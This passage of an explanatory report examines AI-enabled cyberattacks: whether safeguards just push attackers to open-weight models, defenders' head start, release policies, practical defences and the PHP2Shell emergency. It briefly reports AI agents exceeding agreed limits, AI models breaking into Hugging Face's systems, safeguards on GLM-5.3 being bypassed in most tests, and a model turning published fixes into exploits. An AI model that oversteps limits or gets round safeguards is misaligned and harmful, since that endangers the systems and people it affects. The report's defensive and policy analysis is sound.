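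In the earlier example, a public chatbot added 20 successful attacks a year, 11 by skilled attackers and nine by beginners. Suppose safeguards now stop all these attackers from misusing the chatbot, and some switch to a downloaded model.

| Illustrative case | Added by skilled attackers | Added by beginners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Substitute half as helpful; 90% of skilled attackers and 20% of beginners switch | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
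| Substitute 90% as helpful; the same people switch | 8.9 | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| Substitute 90% as helpful; 80% of beginners switch too | 8.9 | 6.5 | 15.4 |

Safeguards prevent about 14 of the 20 attacks if the substitute is poor, but fewer than five if it is good and easy for beginners to use. Making the substitute easier to use does slightly more harm here than making it better, so a simple installer could matter as much as the next model from Z.ai. Real safeguards also miss some attackers, so all these benefits are smaller in practice.

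The objection that attackers will turn to other models therefore applies more to rules aimed at professionals than to measures that discourage beginners, but it gets stronger against both as downloadable models improve. Refusing attackers outright can also lose evidence, because they may never return, while a provider that watches for longer may learn who the victims are. This is a reason to monitor as well as refuse, although a provider that lets an attack continue in order to study it takes a serious risk with someone else's computers.

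### Time to repair

A safeguard can give defenders time even if attackers will eventually get around it. Anthropic says defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before malicious users had a comparable model.

A head start helps defenders only if they can repair flaws and install the updates before it ends. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use. The program's maker takes two months to repair it, and a hospital takes three more to install the update. If a downloadable model that can find the same flaw appears after seven months, the hospital has two months to spare, but if it appears after four, the hospital is exposed for a month.

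Security fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Flaws that defenders have found and fixed may therefore be most dangerous in the days before users receive the update. Faster updates reduce this risk, but a longer head start for defenders doesn't.

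The delay also favours organisations that can act quickly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

### Proposals for open-weight releases

If downloadable models weaken every other safeguard, developers could respond by being more careful about what they publish. The AI Security Institute stresses that developers can't withdraw copies of a model after releasing it, and that users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The institute thinks that combining several measures in training, testing and access could reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety.

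Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's files, it let only selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says Z.ai was delaying the release because the model was better at finding and exploiting flaws. The delay gave those partners a short head start. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the released version's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and the same techniques failed against Claude.

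Moonshot instead tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at attacking computers by removing cybersecurity material from its training. It promised to publish the model's files by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. Raj reports that in Moonshot's own tests, the model's score for finding and exploiting flaws fell from 90.5% to 81%. It failed twice as often but still succeeded about four times in five.

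Moonshot could probably not have removed much more of the model's hacking ability without damaging the product. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model beat GPT-6 Astra on one test of coding agents, by 65.7% to 58.2%. A model that is very good at working out why a program fails will be fairly good at making it fail. Removing that ability also takes it away from defenders who want to find flaws in their own software.

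Governments have done less. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework covers cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but doesn't yet seem to cover open ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's files have been released, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could enforce a ban on open-weight models at all, and how a ban would affect countries that want control over their own technology.

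Critics think such limits would hurt defenders more than attackers. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. Some safety research requires access to the model's files. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it helps prevent a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

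Defenders can also switch to another model when a closed one refuses to help them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in the summer. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues for releasing more closed and open models, because defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before anyone attacks it. Saxe also notes that AI has been able to write deceptive messages for years without transforming crime. This is a fair warning against panic but weak evidence about agents that break into networks, because those agents are much newer. Defenders also have to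 use their advantages, and many small organisations have neither the computing power nor the staff to do so.

The record since GLM-5.3's release gives the critics some support. Blanco reports that, according to AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model more than a month after Z.ai published its files. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. This is some evidence, since an immediate wave of attacks would have been hard to miss, but a month is short, and when attackers run a model on their own computers, no provider has logs to publish. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, so some attackers are already using tools that no provider supervises. Any new limit would come too late for GLM-5.3, because its users already have copies.

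## What can organisations do to protect themselves?

The freight company can make its own network harder to attack, though it can't recall a downloaded model or close a criminal's account. Most protective measures work whichever model a criminal uses, and they also work against criminals who don't use one.

Official advice is therefore mostly familiar. In *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* (2026), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls effective security controls the best defence even as AI finds more flaws. The UK's NCSC makes a similar point in the title of its guidance on attacks by AI agents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The advice fits the cases that AI providers have published, in which attackers with agents mostly used stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws.

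### Which step each defence interrupts

An attack needs a series of steps to succeed, so a defence can help a lot by blocking just one. In the earlier example, an agent that got each of ten steps right 98% of the time completed the attack about 82% of the time. If the company cuts the agent's chance at one step to 20%, the agent completes the attack only about 17% of the time. But if the agent can make five independent attempts at that step, its chance of completing the attack rises to about 56%, so the company also has to notice failed attempts.

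| Defence | Stages it interrupts | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast repair of known flaws | Initial access, privilege escalation, lateral movement | Attackers need less time to exploit a published flaw |
| Sign-in that can't be phished | Initial access, credential access | Fake messages are better and cheaper, but still don't yield a usable password |
| Limited access rights | Privilege escalation, lateral movement, collection | Agents explore a network faster, but a stolen account has the same few rights |
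| Guarded AI keys | Resource development | A stolen key can now pay for an agent's work |
| Tested backups | Impact | Attackers can hit more victims, but a clean copy still restores the files |
| Detection by behaviour | Execution to exfiltration | Altering a malicious file is cheap, but the program still has to do its job |

Organisations should first update the systems that outsiders can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to start with devices at the edge of their networks and then work inwards. It also wants them to install updates by default, except on safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. The exception makes sense because a faulty update to a hospital's infusion pumps could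 harm patients sooner than an attacker would.

Better sign-in methods protect a company even if a chatbot writes a flawless phishing email. A passkey (a secret stored on a phone or computer that replaces the password) works only on the genuine website, as does a hardware key. Codes sent by text message are weaker, because a fake page can collect the code along with the password. But a criminal can get around a passkey if the help desk resets accounts for any caller who sounds convincing.

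Some attacks will still get through, but limited access rights reduce what an intruder can reach. If a clerk needs only this month's invoices, the clerk's account shouldn't give access to ten years of customer records. For higher-risk organisations, the UK agency recommends giving administrators separate computers for their most powerful accounts. Otherwise, an administrator who reads email on the same machine could give an intruder control of those accounts by opening one malicious attachment. Computer Weekly reports that the agency favours concentrating on fundamentals because they reduce the damage however a breach begins.

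A company whose software uses an AI model should limit what a thief could do with a stolen access key. It can make keys expire quickly, set a spending limit and give each program its own key, so that staff can cancel one without stopping the rest. If the freight company normally spends $20 a day on AI and sets a daily limit of $40, a thief can't run up $2,000 in a night. These measures may mainly benefit other organisations, because thieves have used stolen keys to attack them.

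Backups can help a company recover files that a criminal has locked. The company should keep at least one copy that can't be deleted from its ordinary network, and should practise restoring it. Otherwise it may discover during an attack that the copy is incomplete or takes many days to restore. Backups don't protect against a threat to publish stolen data. Criminals made this threat in many of the extortion cases that Anthropic reported, and the only sure protection against it is not to keep the data.

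### Watching what a program does

Digital fingerprints of malicious files are less useful now that groups such as GTG-20006 use AI agents to keep altering the files. But a program that steals passwords still has to read them from where the browser stores them, and anyone who wants the freight company's records still has to copy them. If a clerk's account normally opens 50 records a day and one night opens 40,000, the company should investigate, whatever file is running.

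Organisations can also add decoys cheaply. For example, a company might create an administrator account that no employee needs, so that any attempt to sign in to it is a strong sign of an intruder. AI agents may be particularly likely to try such an account, because they sometimes go beyond agreed limits, as Yu and colleagues found.

Behaviour-based detection can miss a patient attacker who copies only 60 records a day, and an alarm at 3 a.m. is useless if nobody answers it. We also don't know how much detection reduces an attacker's uplift, since tests such as RAND's had no active defenders. Detection is still worth having, because an organisation can't count on keeping every attacker out. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* summarises NCSC guidance that organisations should assume an attacker has already got in.

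### Too many flaws to fix

More than 100,000 software flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share still implies more exploited flaws: about 1,400 among this year's 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 last year at the same rate. The final figure for 2026 could be higher, because attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in November. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* gives a different count of about 400 newly exploited flaws for 2025, from a catalogue kept by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

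The low share does help an organisation decide what to fix first. Suppose 300 of this year's flaws affect the freight company's systems and its staff can fix 30 a week. At 1.4%, attackers somewhere will exploit about four of the 300. Those four will wait about five weeks on average if the staff work in random order, but the staff can probably fix them all in the first week if they start with flaws that CISA lists as exploited.

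However, CISA adds a flaw to its list only after someone has exploited it. About 40 of the 400 flaws in 2025 were "zero-days", meaning that no fix existed when attackers first exploited them. Even an organisation that installed every update immediately could have been an early victim of attacks using these flaws.

### When defenders use AI

Defenders can use AI to read logs, review code and investigate alarms. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that people also send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. It doesn't give the share of correct answers, which matters because wrongly reassuring someone could be worse than not reassuring them.

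AI is especially good at finding software flaws, so the bottleneck is now repairing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. That isn't a final success rate, because some reports may have been recent and some repairs may not have been recorded yet, but the backlog is large. OpenAI has added to the repair work too, saying in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system.

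Suppose volunteers maintain a program and can repair 10 flaws a month. If AI tools send them 40 genuine reports a month, they will have 360 unrepaired flaws after a year. If AI also drafts the repairs, so that they can complete 20 a month, they will still have 240. Real maintainers also receive bad reports. From 1 July to mid-October, the security team for the programming language PHP published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

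Finding a flaw without fixing it can still help, because the owner of an affected system may be able to switch off the vulnerable feature. But anyone else who finds the flaw can still exploit it, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers who stole it.

According to Digital Watch, the UK agency recommends that both AI and people check the results when organisations use AI to find flaws, and it warns about information leaks and the permissions a model receives. Giving an AI agent the administrator's password, for example, may create a new weakness.

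### The PHP emergency

PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites, including Wikipedia. In 2024, after the first outside security audit in years, a PHP developer noticed signs of a serious flaw. Nobody had shown how to exploit it, and each proposed repair risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, which delayed a fix. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and attributes it to consensus decision-making and a lack of resources.

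AI-assisted research then confirmed that the flaw mattered. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit it, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. This suggests that attackers with similar tools might have found it too. The foundation made fixing the flaw its top priority, and its staff eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

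They kept the problem secret while they worked. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately, and nobody publishes the details until a fix is ready. The PHP project also aimed to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). This protects many sites at once, but each additional company that knows the secret could leak it.

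On 20 October, two days before the planned release of PHP's security fixes, the catalogue numbers of two critical flaws began circulating online. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the PHP project brought the release forward to 21 October. Between the leak and the release, website owners knew that PHP had serious flaws but had no update to install. The UK NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* told them to find every system that used PHP, prepare to update it at once and consider taking it offline if they couldn't. *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), from the European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, gave similar advice.

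Many organisations did take systems offline. The British government ordered dozens of official websites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, switched off several systems as a precaution, and some readers temporarily lost access. The Finnish government, Edinburgh's council and the Dutch national cyber agency also had sites down that day (阿利恩 Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). Wikimedia had finished its emergency maintenance by 00:30 UTC on 22 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work*).

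The expected wave of break-ins didn't come. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the leak, and reports mass activity soon after the release. Most of that activity failed. Two large security firms announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) found no sign of mass attacks.

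### Were the shutdowns an overreaction?

Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the security industry faced criticism because the threat it had warned about was slow to appear. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the threat had been an emergency or "mass hysteria".

The owners had to decide whether to close their websites before they knew how hard the flaws were to exploit. Suppose closing a council's website for a day costs £20,000 and a break-in would cost £1 million. Closing it is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%. It was reasonable to fear that it was, because no fix was available and both flaws were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. If a break-in would also cost an online shop £1 million, but closing for a day would lose it £200,000, closing would be worthwhile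 only if the chance were above 20%. The shop could sensibly have stayed open with extra monitoring.

The quiet week that followed doesn't prove that the shutdowns worked, either. By 27 October, owners had updated more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services visible on the internet. If updates and shutdowns had been the main protection, attackers should have broken into many of the rest. Some of those may have had protection that outsiders couldn't see, but the difficulty of exploiting the flaws probably mattered more. Whittaker also thinks luck played a part, and that the next flaws may be easier to exploit.

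A temporary shutdown was a good choice for sites that could close cheaply and update within hours, but it is much less useful for a site whose owner can't update it. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of them because the October fix had been incomplete.

### Who is still exposed?

CISA gave American federal agencies three days to install the PHP fixes. A small shop with an old website has no such deadline and may not know that the site uses PHP. The person who built the site may no longer be available, and updating PHP may break features such as the booking form. Greig reports experts' concern that millions of sites run versions too old to update realistically. The shop's best option is probably to move to a hosting company that handles updates, or to close the site if customers rarely use it.

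Public bodies often have the same problem with systems they can't close. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose maker no longer updates its software, and replacing the scanner could cost far more than the hospital's yearly security budget. The hospital can separate the scanner from the internet and most of its own network, which limits the damage but takes skilled work. The UK NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

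Better AI doesn't automatically help smaller organisations. OpenAI acknowledges that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run its strongest security models. Trusted access schemes may give a small hospital a list of 200 weaknesses, but if the hospital has only one IT technician, that technician still has to fix them.

Volunteer-run software leaves everyone who uses it exposed, including large companies. PHP is better off than many such projects because a foundation pays some of its developers and several security firms have audited it. Even so, Whittaker says that PHP's bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that big technology companies don't pay their share. If 10,000 companies each paid $50 a year towards a program they all use, they would raise $500,000, enough to employ a few engineers. But each company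 gets the same repairs whether it pays or not, so most have little reason to contribute.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Some people expect defenders to win in the end because a software maker can permanently fix a flaw for every customer who installs the update, while an attacker has to break into each company separately. Defenders can also check software before anyone attacks it, as Saxe points out, so attackers with the same AI may have fewer flaws left to find.

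This argument depends on makers repairing flaws faster than they create new ones. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 undiscovered or unrepaired flaws.

| Illustrative case | New flaws a year | Repairs a year | Flaws left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI finds flaws, people repair them | 100 | 150 | 750 |
| AI also drafts the repairs | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| AI drafts repairs and writes much more new code | 300 | 250 | 1,250 |

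Defenders gain a lot in the third case and are worse off in the fourth, even though AI is equally good at repairs in both. How carefully companies check AI-written code may therefore matter as much as how well AI finds old flaws. Safer design would also help. The UK agency wants makers to use programming methods that prevent whole classes of memory error, and technology that limits the damage from any errors that remain.

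AI may favour attackers because it can turn a published software fix into an attack, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test, before organisations have installed the fix. An attacker also needs only one way in, can tolerate hundreds of failures and doesn't have to keep the victim's business running. Fixing code also does little to stop a criminal who signs in with a stolen password or talks an employee into making a payment.

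For the next year or two, attackers seem to have the advantage over organisations that are slow to update. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the UK NCSC expects updates to address "decades of technical debt", or maintenance that makers and owners have put off. Attackers can exploit the resulting weaknesses until defenders fix them. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, said it was no longer safe to assume that attackers would be many months behind the best AI, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

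OpenAI is confident that AI can shift the balance towards defence if trusted defenders get it quickly. We should be somewhat sceptical because OpenAI sells them the tools, but its reasoning is sound for organisations that can act on what the tools find. A browser maker with good engineers and automatic updates may already gain more from AI than its attackers do. A florist or a small hospital will probably gain later, when its software suppliers start to find flaws, fix them and install the updates without waiting for the customer to act.
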